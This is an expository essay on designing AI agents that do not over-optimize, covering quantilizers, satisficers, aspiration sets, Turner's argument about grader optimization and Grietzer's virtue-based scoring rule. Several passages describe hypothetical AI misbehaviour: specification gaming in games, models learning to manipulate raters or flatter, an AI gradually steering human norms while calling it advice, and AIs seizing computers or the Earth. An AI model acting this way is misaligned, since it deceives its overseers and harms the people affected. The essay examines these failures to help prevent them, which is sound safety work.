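In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned this kind of restraint into an exact choice rule. An agent that follows the rule, called a quantilizer, starts with a base distribution, such as the actions people usually take in a situation and how often they take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top share q (the top tenth if q = 0.1), and picks from that share at random.

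No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Suppose each action *a* also has a hidden cost c(a), which is never negative. If D(a) is its probability in the base distribution and Q(a) its probability for the quantilizer, then

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

With q = 0.1, the agent is at most ten times as likely to take any action as it would be if it imitated people, so the expected hidden harm is also at most ten times as large. Taylor proved that no other rule within this limit on each action's probability gets more expected utility.

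Suppose 1% of past clinic managers hired ten doctors and no nurses, 9% hired seven doctors and three nurses, 20% hired six and four, 50% hired five and five, and 20% hired four and six. A quantilizer ranks these splits using the faulty score, which gives 3 points per doctor and 2 per nurse.

| | Chance of hiring no nurses | Average patients a day |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating past managers (q = 1) | 1% | 24.0 |
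| Quantilizing with q = 0.5 | 2% | 23.4 |
| Quantilizing with q = 0.1 | 10% | 18.9 |
| Maximizing the score | 100% | 0 |

Quantilizing is much safer than maximizing here, but imitating past managers is better still, because they already hired about the right number of doctors and selecting for a higher score can only make the choice worse. If most of them had hired too few, selecting for a higher score would have correctly favored hiring more, and a quantilizer could have improved on their choices.

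When a quantilizer's base distribution comes from human actions, its choices also reflect what people notice. Few past managers dismissed their last nurse, because they could see that she was needed, even though the score doesn't protect her. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, applies the same reasoning to a system that is supposed to cure cancer. The system could reduce cancer rates by making some other fatal illness more common. A base distribution drawn from human actions would make such a plan very unlikely, but the system would also repeat people's oversights.

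In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested the rule in three computer games with faulty scores, using recordings of people playing. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards but earned its score by leaning forwards. In another, a pinball player could pile up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In the third, a car was supposed to finish quickly but was rewarded for being far to the right. Programs trained to maximize these scores exploited them in all three games, and the quantilizers did better.

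The results against imitation were less impressive. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines, but only the strictest quantilizer, with q = 0.01, clearly beat imitation, and only in the hopping game. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. Each quantilizer learned from a limited number of recordings, 380 for pinball, so it only approximated the rule that Taylor analysed.

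The guarantee also depends on what the score might miss. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey explains that quantilization fits cases where an action can turn out much worse than its score suggests, but not much better. If the hidden losses are limited and the hidden gains are not, either imitating or maximizing has the better guarantee. If neither is limited, only imitating has any guarantee.

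Long sequences of decisions are another weak point. Ten decisions with q = 0.1 could make some sequence of actions 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution, so steps that are each ordinary can add up to a very unusual plan. The agent could quantilize over whole plans instead. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the rule to sequences by adding a penalty to the reward, and gives an algorithm that isn't fundamentally slower than ordinary maximizing.

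### Can a satisficer stay one?

Satisficing seems simpler, since the manager who required four doctors and four nurses did well without a base distribution, but Stuart Armstrong argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that an agent may not remain a satisficer. His satisficer aims only for a set level of expected utility. If it can rewrite its own program, becoming a maximizer is often an easy way to reach that level, because an agent that maximizes utility will get at least as much as one that doesn't.

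This argument shows only that a satisficer has no reason to avoid becoming a maximizer. If it can reach its threshold in other ways, it has no reason to prefer this one, and the definition of a satisficer doesn't specify which it will choose. This is still a problem for a designer, because the options that satisfy it may include building a maximizer and leaving it running.

A comment on Armstrong's post describes a case where the satisficer does have a reason to become a maximizer. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips. A game show will toss a coin and give her eight if she loses. If she wins, it will offer her nine, and then ten if she refuses the nine. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the nine, so she can expect only 8.5. A maximizer would hold out for ten and could expect nine, so she rewrites herself as one. She could also have avoided the problem by choosing a plan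 for the whole show and sticking to it, much as Bratman's diner does with her glass of wine.

Other readers suggested capping the utility function, so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing. The agent would still have a reason to become more certain that it has nine, and Armstrong notes that it might count them obsessively. A clinic manager who maximized the probability of having four doctors and four nurses could keep recruiting reserves forever, in case somebody resigned.

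Having many standards may help more. One commenter argues that a plan that meets hundreds of separate standards, covering much of what people care about, is unlikely to wreck the rest. Armstrong replies that an agent can combine the standards into a single number, the smallest margin by which any of them is met, and satisfice on that. He is right about the mathematics, but an agent that looks at hundreds of things still has fewer ways to do damage than one that looks at a single thing, even if each agent's standards can be written as one number.

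A quantilizer may avoid the problem of handing over to a maximizer. MIRI points out that doing so can be a good way to satisfice, but that a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it because people hardly ever do it.

### Aiming for a range

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and his collaborators have developed agents that don't try to maximize anything. The simplest kind, described in *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, tries to make the expected value of some quantity equal a target. Overshooting the target counts as failure, so the agent has a reason not to hand its task to a maximizer.

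*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends this to several quantities at once. The user specifies a range of acceptable combinations, called an aspiration set, and doesn't have to combine the quantities into one score. For example, she might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, at no more than a euro each.

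At each step, the agent picks a candidate action by any criterion and calculates which totals could still follow. If the action would put the target out of reach, the agent chooses randomly between it and an action that misses in the opposite direction. Suppose the target is an average of five doctors, and the candidate action leads to at least six on average while another leads to at most three. Taking the candidate with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3 can give an average of exactly five. The agent then sets a new target for the remaining steps and repeats the process.

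Many actions usually meet the target, so designers can add safety criteria for choosing among them. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that resemble a default policy, such as what people normally do, and avoiding states from which the agent could cause disorder in its surroundings. They advise against maximizing even these criteria and suggest that the agent choose partly at random, because a random acceptable action is unlikely to be especially harmful.

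The guarantee concerns averages, so an agent could meet it and still leave the clinic unable to treat patients. An agent that aims for an average of five doctors and five nurses could toss a coin between ten doctors and ten nurses. It would meet the target on average, but the clinic would always lack either doctors or nurses. Dima and colleagues propose favouring actions that make the total vary less. The user could also set a target for the probability of an event, such as at least a 95% chance of having four or more of each.

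Their algorithm also needs a finite model of the world with known probabilities, although they think learned estimates could replace these. It still involves some maximizing. With a single quantity, the agent has to work out the most and the least it could get to know which targets are reachable, though it needn't carry out the plans that would lead to those extremes.

An aspiration set doesn't protect anything it doesn't mention, either. An agent told to staff the clinic could still take people from the fire brigade if that were the easiest way to fill the posts, and to prevent this, its designers would have to notice the fire brigade themselves. But once the clinic has the staff it needs, filling extra posts doesn't help the agent meet its target, so it has no ongoing reason to take more people.

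## Values that direct the search for options

Quantilizers and aspiration sets limit what an agent does with its options, but an agent might also avoid extremes because of which options it looks for. Klingefjord and colleagues think that values collected as attention policies are hard to pursue to excess, because each applies only in certain situations. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that if an agent's values direct its search for plans, those values don't have to withstand an all-out search for their flaws.

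### One value per context

Klingefjord and colleagues tie every value in their moral graph to a context. In their trial the context was the user's question, but they suggest it could also be part of a conversation or of a longer task. Because different values apply in different contexts, a model trained on the graph would not pursue a single goal in everything it did, and they think this makes it less likely to push any one value too hard.

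Values that depend on context would prevent some extremes. A chatbot that tried to make the user curious in every conversation might explain the chemistry of smoke to someone whose kitchen was on fire. With context-dependent values, it would focus on the user's safety instead.

But Klingefjord and colleagues concede that over-optimization could still occur within a context. Some contexts last a long time. A clinic manager may be deciding whom to hire for as long as she has the job, and she could dismiss the last nurse in a single decision.

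Switching between contexts could also create an incentive to move users into contexts where the chatbot scores higher. Suppose developers score a chatbot on whole conversations, and it averages 9 out of 10 when users are curious but 6 when they are in distress. The chatbot could raise its score by steering users away from whatever is upsetting them. Scoring each answer separately would remove this incentive, but the chatbot would get no credit for an answer that helped the user later.

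Their other reason is that goals and preferences are only proxies for what people care about, and that attention policies are much closer to it. A closer proxy is certainly better if nobody optimizes it very hard, but it can still fail when someone does. The clinic manager who gave 3 points per doctor and 2 per nurse was counting the right things, and she still ended up treating nobody.

When the team announced the paper on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, one reader praised the work but disputed this claim. If developers optimized heavily for text that people rate highly on particular values, the reader wrote, they would face the usual problems, such as a model learning to manipulate the raters. On this view, the moderation comes from how the values are used. A language model trained on ordinary human writing will follow them only mildly if it is simply shown them.

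Suppose a language model that has been shown a values card writes a manipulative answer once in a million attempts, and raters always prefer that answer to any other. The developers have the model write several drafts and send the user the highest-rated one.

| Drafts per question | Chance that the user gets the manipulative answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 100 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |

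Picking the best of n drafts can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was, much as a quantilizer, which samples from the top fraction q of actions, can make an action at most 1/q times as likely. Training can raise an answer's likelihood further, because each round starts from the model the last round produced. After enough rounds, the model's drafts may no longer resemble ordinary writing.

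The format in which values are written could still affect how easily a model fools its raters. Raters can more easily check whether an answer helped someone find a mentor than whether it was "helpful". Testing this would require training two copies of a model, one on values cards and one on ordinary written principles, with equal optimization pressure, and seeing which began to fool its raters first.

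Klingefjord and colleagues also hope that a superintelligent AI could one day propose new values and arrows for the graph, which people would then check. They point out that participants in their trial could already judge whether a change from one value to another was a gain in wisdom. But if the AI aimed to get its proposals accepted, it would benefit from searching for whatever people found most convincing, which is the kind of search Turner's argument is about.

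### Wanting diamonds and wanting high ratings

Turner's main example is an AI that is supposed to make diamonds. It could have an "actor" that proposes plans and a "grader" that predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. The actor looks for the plan with the highest rating. Turner calls this grader optimization, and thinks it is a mistake to expect diamonds from it. If an error in the grader would give some plan an enormous rating, that plan meets the actor's goal, however few diamonds it produces.

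He compares this AI with two people, one fanatical about white diamonds and the other about pink ones. They don't want quite the same thing, but he expects that both would make diamonds if they became superintelligent. The AI that wants high ratings wouldn't, even though the ratings are supposed to be about diamonds.

In another example, a mother wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be working hard. The second would give him a reason to find out what fools her.

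In Turner's example, the first boy's friends greet him at the school gate and start talking about a video game. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream about it in his maths lesson, so he looks for an excuse to get away and asks another boy about problem 3 of the homework. He notices this threat to his hard work and thinks of a way out because he cares about working hard. He never compares all possible mornings or tries to give himself a high mark for effort.

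For Turner, a value is an influence on decisions that operates in some range of situations. Someone who values candy has thousands of small tendencies that past rewards have built up, such as planning to get candy when she is hungry and it is within reach. If she stopped salivating at the word "candy", she would still value it. In symbols, a person's policy is a function

π : C → A

from mental contexts C to actions A, which can include what to think about next. Her values are parts of this function. Turner concludes that "maximize my candy value" is, taken literally, a type error, because a part of π needn't assign a number to anything.

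Like attention policies, these influences apply only in some situations and affect what comes to mind. But people adopt and endorse Edelman's policies, whereas someone can have an influence in Turner's sense without endorsing it. Turner imagines an otherwise considerate man who becomes abusive to his wife whenever they stay at a particular holiday home. If the man knows this about himself, his other values will lead him to keep away from the house.

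Turner's argument can be set out like this:

1. Any practical way of rating plans makes some huge mistakes, and a clever enough agent can think of plans that exploit them.
2. An agent whose goal is a high rating has a reason to look for those plans.
3. Such an agent is therefore safe only if its grader can handle every plan the agent might think of, and nobody knows how to build a grader like that.
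4. An agent's values can instead influence which plans it thinks of.
5. An agent that wants diamonds, and can predict where its own thinking will lead, expects few diamonds from a search for plans that would fool it. So it doesn't carry out that search.
6. Its values therefore have to work well only for the plans it is likely to consider.

Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an actor of equal intelligence, and about 90% confident that nobody would do so even if the grader were reasonably smarter than the actor.

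The fifth step is the most important, and it describes something people do. A diner who knows that restaurants buy fake reviews won't sort every restaurant in the country by rating and go to the first. She will ask friends or stick to places she can check. She still uses ratings, but because she wants a good dinner, she avoids searches that would mislead her.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align AI that would learn roughly as the brain does, makes the same point in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023). If a supervillain threatened to blow up the moon, Byrnes wouldn't try to make himself believe that a paper circle on his ceiling was the moon, because he would judge that plan by his present values, and he values the moon itself. A commenter on the passage notes that humans fail at this all the time.

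Turner accepts that an agent with the right values can still be fooled. A reader called tailcalled suggested that the hard-working boy might read some popular neuroscience, conclude that surgery would help him concentrate, and ask a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen, but said the boy would have made the mistake by accident, whereas a grader optimizer looks for such mistakes on purpose. He also thinks one value can lead an agent to misjudge what serves another. For example, someone who wants a gold laptop may persuade himself that buying it would help the economy.

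Vivek Hebbar, another researcher, suggested that an agent could be loyal to an ideal utility function and still reach the conclusion in step 5. Because it would know its own utility estimates were rough, it would expect bad results from searching widely and taking the plan with the highest estimate. Turner replied that people have no ideal function behind their ordinary decision-influences. He may be right about people, but Hebbar's agent would still be protected. The protection seems to come from knowing that its judgement is fallible, which doesn't require giving up utility functions.

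### A short list is only as good as its source

Some early critics thought Turner was against rating plans at all. He answered that if he thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, he isn't a grader optimizer. He would be one if his only goal in life were to find the plan that he would rate as the most fun. Byrnes returns to the dispute in *RL training processes create actors, not graders*, and he too distinguishes having a part that grades plans from aiming at its grades. He thinks the brain has such a part, and reports that Turner confirmed he was criticizing only the practice of aiming at the grades.

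Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, objected most persistently in the comments. He didn't think an agent was safer just because it considered only two or three plans, since those plans aren't chosen at random and their safety depends on whatever produced them.

Suppose an AI considers plans in lists of three and always prefers making pictures of diamonds to making diamonds. If one in a thousand of the plans it thinks of involves pictures, 0.3% of its lists will include such a plan. If half of the plans involve pictures, 87.5% of its lists will include one.

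Shah described how an AI could come to think of pictures so often. During training, it might put a picture of a diamond in front of its camera, and the trainers might reward it because they thought the diamond was real. Or they might reward it for thinking "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", which led to diamonds at the time. Much later, it might fill the universe with quartz. The mother could have similar bad luck if her son came to value challenges, signed up for harder and harder courses, and got worse and worse grades.

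None of these agents wants to fool itself. The one that values pictures, for example, would take great care to make real ones. So Turner's fifth step can be true of an agent with the wrong values, in which case it protects those values.

People's short lists also seem to depend on past rewards. But when Morris and colleagues asked people to imagine having just had dental surgery, most chose a suitable food even though other favourites had come to mind, because they judged the foods by a different standard from the one that had brought them to mind. An AI that had learned both to look for pictures and to prefer them would have no second standard by which to notice the mistake.

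Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. If an AI lost its tendency to adjust plans to yield more diamonds, it would adjust fewer plans, but it wouldn't build a universe without diamonds. Shah agreed about missing tendencies but worried about wrong ones, which would direct the search just as powerfully as the right ones.

Charles Foster, who had commented on Turner's drafts, defended him on different grounds. He argued that trainers may end up with something they didn't intend under either design, such as a faulty grader or the wrong values, but only grader optimization adds an actor that searches for the grader's errors. Shah answered that whether two problems are worse than one depends on how big they are. He also thought a good grader could look at much more than the finished plan, including the reasoning behind it and the agent's whole training history.

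### The conflict off-stage

Byrnes objected that Turner had only hidden the conflict by leaving out the programmer, who wants diamonds as he understands them. If the programmer builds a grader, the AI may exploit differences between his idea of a diamond and what the grader scores highly. If he gives the AI the value directly, it will pursue diamonds as it understands them, and may come up with what it considers a brilliant new way of making diamonds but the programmer considers a loophole.

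Turner answered an objection of this kind by saying that having different values from someone isn't the same as searching for the differences. If he likes lattes and his child likes mochas, the child isn't looking for drinks that he would dislike. He granted that an AI that wanted only paperclips would make plans systematically bad for people, but he said this was because it would compete with them for power and resources.

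This is correct about what the AI is trying to do, but it offers limited reassurance. The clinic manager who counts only doctors has nothing against nurses, but she dismisses them all because they take up posts that could go to doctors.

In Shah's example of a diamond factory, the search for errors again happens inside the AI. The AI truly wants diamonds and runs so many factories that even a 0.001% gain in efficiency is worth having. It thinks of a process that uses less energy but leaves some impurities in the stones. It isn't sure whether these would still be diamonds, so it has to spend time working out exactly what it means by "diamond". Shah said one could describe this as the AI's search for efficiency attacking its own concept of a diamond, which the AI must then defend. He asked how this differed from an actor attacking a grader.

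Foster thought the AI's case differed because its wish for diamonds would govern all of its thinking, including its thinking about purity. The AI could look for savings that didn't raise the question of purity. If it decided that 99.9% purity was acceptable, it might first find a way to commit itself never to lower the threshold again.

Such a commitment could matter a great deal. If the AI accepted stones with 0.1% less diamond each time, and treated the new stones as its standard, they would be only half diamond after about 700 changes. Each change would look trivial, and the AI would never have tried to fool itself. To avoid this drift, it has to notice that a small engineering question is also a question about what it values. Wanting diamonds doesn't guarantee that it will notice, and a busy factory manager could easily miss it.

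Shah added that an agent that cares about ratings could be just as careful. Turner had described a man called Bill who wants only to believe that he has diamonds, and who studies neuroscience to delude himself better. Bill might do years of research before putting electrodes in his brain, for fear that the person enjoying the belief would no longer be him. Foster conceded that he had claimed too much in saying that every grader optimizer works against its own interests. If an agent wants only high ratings, fooling the grader isn't a mistake from its point of view.

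### How the agent learned what to look for

Turner sketched a short program to illustrate his idea. It begins with a plan to do nothing, generates five possible changes to the plan, and accepts the first one it predicts will lead to more diamonds. It repeats this until it can't find an improvement. Shah was surprised, because this looked to him like an ordinary maximizer with a grader inside.

The sketch makes the "type error" less important than it first seemed, because the program gives each plan a number, the predicted count of diamonds, and keeps trying to raise it. If this agent is safer than a grader optimizer, the reason can't be that its values have no numbers.

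Turner first said that making the program predict the grader's output instead of the number of diamonds would turn it into a grader optimizer. Shah replied that the two programs would then search in the same way, so everything would depend on whether the grader was easier to fool than the AI's own predictions. Turner then added that the two programs would also think of different plans. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman think of different plans, as well as rating them differently, because they have spent years caring about different things. Likewise, an AI that had been rewarded for getting high ratings would often think of studying the grader, while one that had been rewarded for making diamonds rarely would. He admitted that he still had no exact definition of a grader optimizer.

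Shah accepted that training would affect which plans an agent thought of. But he said that if this is what makes one agent safer than another, the argument has to be about how each was trained, and that Turner had mostly compared agents as though their training were already finished. Shah's objection seems right. Turner gives a convincing account of how an agent with good values would search, but it doesn't follow that training on diamonds produces such an agent.

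Good habits of search might also not last. Thane Ruthenis, another researcher, argued that people can work out what their habits are for and then pursue that goal directly. Someone who dislikes spiders might agree to sleep in a haunted house to win a bet, because the situation is new to him and he doesn't think of spiders. If he has worked out that he wants to avoid spiders, he can check every plan for them, even in unfamiliar places. That makes him more capable, but it also gives him a goal he can push to extremes. Ruthenis expected a superintelligent AI to eventually turn all its values into a single utility function, just as a kind person with many separate scruples may become a utilitarian and do something terrible for the greater good.

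Foster doubted that many people do this. He thought most people who take up utilitarianism go on making nearly all their decisions as before, because their other values resist being replaced. A man who values time with his family wouldn't spend several years ranking every possible world by how much family time it contained. Foster also saw no need for a separate planner that could take over from the habits, since he thought planning was just the same habits applied to imagined situations. Neither he nor Ruthenis had evidence about minds much more capable than ours.

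### The argument since 2022

Turner later reread his post and wrote that he was still excited about it, as a "medium-sized insight" that might eventually apply to language models trained to act as agents. Byrnes has developed the question of training further. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he argues that training makes an AI's desires match its reward more and more closely, including any mistakes in the reward. An AI rewarded for positive feedback may end up forcing people to give that feedback. One way to prevent this is to stop changing the AI's desires at some point, and Turner's diamond-maker is meant to do this for itself. Once it wants diamonds and understands its own training, it avoids experiences that would make it want something else, much as Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to start craving cigarettes.

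But an AI whose desires stop changing early has to apply them to situations that never came up in training. Byrnes thinks people underestimate how hard this is because of how they use terms like "human flourishing". They judge whether a strange new technology would help humans flourish by imagining it from several angles and noticing how they react. An AI might have the concept without those reactions, and misapply it in ways that look absurd to us. Byrnes describes the choice between too much training and too little as "pick your poison", and offers no solution.

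A reader replied that models like Claude Opus already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions they got from training. Byrnes had partly anticipated this. He thinks science fiction on the internet has made many strange scenarios familiar to language models, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would handle truly new cases. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution*, a critique of Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, takes a similar position. It describes language models' nuanced grasp of human values as good news, but expresses doubt that their concepts match ours precisely enough to survive optimization.

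The order in which an AI learns its motives may matter most. Stopping the learning at the right moment can preserve a good motive only if the AI learned it before the bad one. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes suspects that an AI rewarded with human approval would learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because people react at once to how it comes across. He has more hope for an AI that starts out disliking confusion and comes to take pride in explaining things truthfully, but he isn't sure how that would work even in people.

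Turner's side would have to show that an AI trained to make diamonds comes to look for diamonds, even if its trainers sometimes reward pictures of diamonds by mistake. The AI would also have to learn to avoid fooling itself before it became good at finding plans that could fool it. Shah's side would have to show that the same training mistakes do about as much damage to this AI as to one that wants high ratings. Researchers could begin by training small agents and rewarding a picture in, say, one case out of a hundred. They could then record which plans each agent considers when both diamonds and pictures are available. They would need to record rejected plans too, because an agent that makes diamonds but keeps thinking of pictures might behave differently once it can search for longer.

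## Promoting a value only in its own manner

Turner's diamond-maker avoids plans that would fool it, because it expects few diamonds from them. It has no such reason to avoid harmful methods, such as seizing a country's mines. Peli Grietzer, who works on philosophy and AI alignment, thinks many human values restrict how people may promote them. In *After Orthogonality* (2026), an essay in The Gradient, he argues that someone who cares about mathematics promotes it mathematically, and someone who cares about kindness promotes it kindly.

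Pettit treated promoting a value and honouring it as rival responses. Lena honours promise-keeping when she guards Tom's secret. If she had the kind of value Grietzer describes, she would also want her friends to keep their promises, and she might encourage them by showing how much people trust someone reliable. But she wouldn't break her own promise to get them to keep theirs.

### Mathematics that leads to more mathematics

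Grietzer describes mathematics, friendship and sport as practices, a term he adapts from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. He defines a practice as a network of actions, tendencies to act, resources, and standards for judging actions. It also has to sustain itself, so actions that score well by its standards must reliably lead to more such actions.

His main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao. Mathematicians value elegant proofs, clear explanations, strong theorems and much else. Tao observes that work good in one of these ways tends to lead to work good in the others, and that the best work builds on earlier results and opens the way to later ones.

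Grietzer makes this a requirement, which he calls the material efficacy condition. Among mathematical actions, those that are best as mathematics must also be roughly the best at bringing about good mathematics later. Bribing a minister to fund mathematics departments might do more for future mathematics than any proof, but it isn't a mathematical action, so the condition doesn't cover it. Grietzer allows for odd exceptions, such as a billionaire who will give $100 billion to mathematics if a leading mathematician does some long division by hand.

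Some values, such as lavish spending, fail this condition, because the more lavishly someone spends this year, the less they can spend next year. But revenge may meet it, because a killing in a feud gives both families reasons and opportunities for more killings. Grietzer concedes that some forms of "anti-excellence" also spread themselves. The condition therefore helps identify values that can last, whether or not they are good.

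Grietzer also uses the condition to explain how people argue about what is worthwhile. Physicists often defend quantum physics by pointing to the technology it made possible. Grietzer takes the technology as evidence that quantum physics is a healthy part of something larger that people value. A consequentialist may instead conclude that only the technology matters and that valuing the physics as well counts the same benefit twice. Edelman's honest friend reasons as Grietzer does when she takes the benefits of honesty as evidence that honesty is part of a good friendship.

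This way of valuing something limits the damage that a confident person can do. Suppose a scientist is sure of her theory and fakes some data to get it accepted sooner. This spreads the truth faster if she is right, but if she is wrong, it spreads an error and makes the error harder to find. A scientist who promotes her theory only by publishing honest work lets her colleagues find out whether it is right. Grietzer cites the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright's work on fraud to argue that a community of scientists who cared only about maximizing truth would predictably resort to methods like faking data.

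Grietzer thinks quantities such as the amount of great philosophy make little sense outside the practice they belong to. If Aristotle's philosophy was a great achievement, should someone who wants as much great philosophy as possible fill the universe with copies of ancient Greece? He thinks any answer would be arbitrary. A philosopher deciding what to work on doesn't need to answer this question, because she only has to compare ways of contributing to the philosophy that exists.

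### A nurse at the end of her shift

Kindness has no subject matter of its own. People can do mathematics kindly, or run a hospital kindly, so Grietzer calls kindness an adverbial practice. A mathematician can stick to mathematical actions, but there is no separate set of activities for a kind person to stick to. Grietzer therefore proposes a rule for choosing among all the actions open to an agent, which adds two scores:

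score(a) = f(k(a)) + g(E[K | a])

Here k(a) is how kind the action *a* is, and E[K | a] is the total kindness the agent can expect from her own later actions if she does *a*. We call f the act score and g the future score. Both have an upper limit, and the future score's limit is lower.

Grietzer doesn't give numbers, so suppose the act score runs from 0 to 10 and the future score from 0 to 3. A nurse is finishing a long shift, and one of her patients is frightened. She could sit with him until morning, but then she would be exhausted and short-tempered all week. She could sit with him until midnight and then go home to sleep. Or she could falsely accuse a colleague to her manager. He would lose his job, and she would get the promotion he was expecting, which would let her be kind to hundreds of patients.

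| | Act score | Future score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sit with the patient until morning | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Lie about the colleague | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Sit with the patient until midnight | 7 | 2 | 9 |

She stays until midnight. If she added up all the kindness she would ever show, she would lie, because years of running a ward kindly would outweigh one cruel act. Under Grietzer's rule, future kindness can make up for at most three points of unkindness now, however many patients she could help.

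The limit gives kindness some of the protection that McDowell wanted from silencing, although the nurse still counts the promotion as a reason to lie. Unlike a lexical ranking, it also doesn't paralyze her over small risks. If a remark that would otherwise score 8 has a 1% chance of hurting someone and scoring 2, its expected act score falls only to 7.94, so she can still make it.

But the limit makes her insensitive to high stakes. Once the future score is close to 3, a cruel act that would let her help a million people scores hardly higher than one that would let her help a thousand. Grietzer thinks we should want this. An agent that expects enormous future kindness from a cruel act has probably misunderstood kindness, and we know much better what a kind act looks like here and now. This is a good reason to distrust such predictions, but the agent will also refuse to act in the rare case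 where the prediction is correct.

### Acts that only look kind

The nurse is still maximizing, since she picks whatever has the highest total. Grietzer grants in a footnote that a utility function can describe agents of this kind, though he says the function would look unnatural. Whether the rule avoids extreme choices therefore depends on which acts score well and what else the agent could do.

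Suppose the ward is so short of staff that every honest option leaves somebody frightened and alone. If the best honest option scores 4 for the act and 0 for the future, the lie wins by 5 to 4. Grietzer expects such cases to be rare, because he thinks there is almost always something very kind to do that also promotes kindness later. This is the material efficacy condition applied to kindness, and it is a claim about the world that could be false for some agents or in some places.

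The nurse could also misjudge the lie. Suppose she persuades herself that her colleague is careless and that she is protecting his patients. She might then score the accusation 7 for the act, which with 3 for the future totals 10, and she would make it. This takes an error of only five points, whereas Turner worried about enormous ones.

Byrnes describes a similar danger in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026). People who are good at changing what others want usually think they are inspiring or advising them, and hardly ever think they are manipulating them. Byrnes imagines an AI that wants to follow social norms and avoid manipulating people, but also wants paperclips. He expects it to shift people's norms gradually towards paperclips while telling itself that it is giving "helpful counsel". The nurse has no separate desire like the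 one for paperclips, but her future score gives her a motive to describe the lie generously.

The rule can also fail when someone delegates. Suppose the nurse asks an ambitious cousin on the hospital board to look after her career, knowing that he will invent the accusation himself. Asking a relative for help may look harmless, and her future score covers only her own later acts. Grietzer mentions a richer version of the rule with a third score for other agents' future acts, but many kind acts elsewhere could outweigh the cousin's lie in that score. It is better for her act score to rate the request itself as unkind because of what she expects her cousin to do, which takes a good understanding of what people do through others.

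In *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, a 2023 post with the same rule, Grietzer says the agent needn't contain explicit ratings. The rule only describes how the agent behaves. An agent that had simply become kind might never search for acts that a rater would overrate. A reader of the post called the idea meaningless or tautological. The idea does have content, because people can investigate whether kinder acts lead to more kindness later. But "promote kindness kindly" doesn't define kindness for an agent that doesn't already understand it.

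Grietzer's suggestion for training uses ratings again. Developers would have a model, most likely a language model, rate how kind each act is, and would reward an AI for kind acts. If this worked, the trained AI could help to build a better rater, and human experts would judge whether the new rater captured kindness more accurately than the old one. He adds that developers must be able to make the AI more capable without making it less kind at any step. He compares this to engineering management, where the most effective managers may be ruthless but a nice manager can still learn a great deal about managing well. Shah's concern about faulty rewards applies here. If the first rater often rates flattery as kindness, the AI may learn to flatter, and then help to train a rater that rates flattery even higher, unless the experts notice.

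Nobody appears to have tested the rule in training. Grietzer's fundraising page for the work on Manifund, *Virtue Ethical Rationality and Training Dynamics*, includes plans to start gathering evidence and to write testable guidelines for training language models. He later reported that he had refined the theory using criticism from decision theory experts and would design experiments after publishing it.

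### Harvesting the Earth for computers

Grietzer asks whether an AI that promoted mathematics only mathematically would leave the rest of the world alone. Mathematics seems safer to value than kindness, because proving theorems rarely harms anyone. But a human mathematician also picks up pens, takes the bus to her office and might buy amphetamines to work longer, and an AI mathematician might search the web for papers. Grietzer asks whether, if these count as parts of doing mathematics, harvesting the Earth for computing power counts too.

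The rule's result depends on where one act ends and the next begins. Suppose we score mathematical excellence using the same ranges. Seizing the world's computers isn't mathematics, so as a separate act it scores 0 for the act and at most 3 for the future, less than a modest theorem that scores 5. But if the AI treats the seizure as the first step of a magnificent proof, the whole project might score 10 for the act and 3 for the future.

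Grietzer thinks a practice probably has natural boundaries that exclude seizing the Earth, but he admits there may be several good places to draw them. He suggests making these boundaries more stable by pairing mathematics with separate support practices for things like raising money, coaching and maintaining buildings. A support practice has its own standards. A good couples therapist, for example, affects a relationship deeply, but she has a different job from the two people in it and shouldn't run it for them.

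This account helps explain how to support people without taking over what they are doing, but, as Grietzer recognizes, it does much less to protect everyone else. He imagines an AI therapist on Mars that looks after one couple's marriage very well and harvests the Earth to build computers so that it can do this better. The clinic manager also has a support practice, since she finds the staff that medicine needs. She might fully respect her doctors' and nurses' judgement and still take posts from the fire brigade.

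Grietzer's solution is for people and AIs to carry out every practice kindly, honestly, peacefully and with care. The therapist should leave the Earth alone because taking it would be unkind to the people who live there, and the manager should leave the fire brigade alone for a similar reason. This is sensible, but it means valuing mathematics in the right way isn't enough to make an AI mathematician safe. The AI also needs general virtues, and they have to prevail when they conflict with what would be best for mathematics.

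Grietzer doesn't specify how an agent should combine the scores for several practices. Adding them up could undo the protection, for example in an AI that values mathematics, physics and kindness and can earn up to 13 points for each.

| | Mathematics | Physics | Kindness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seize the world's computers | 13 | 13 | 0 | 26 |
| Work with the computers it has | 5 | 5 | 9 | 19 |

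If the AI scored only mathematics and kindness, it would leave the computers where they are, by 14 to 13. Adding physics reverses the result, and every further practice that could use more computers would strengthen the case for moving them. The AI could instead refuse any act that falls below a minimum score for kindness, whatever its other scores. This would treat kindness as satisficing does, and somebody would have to set the minimum.

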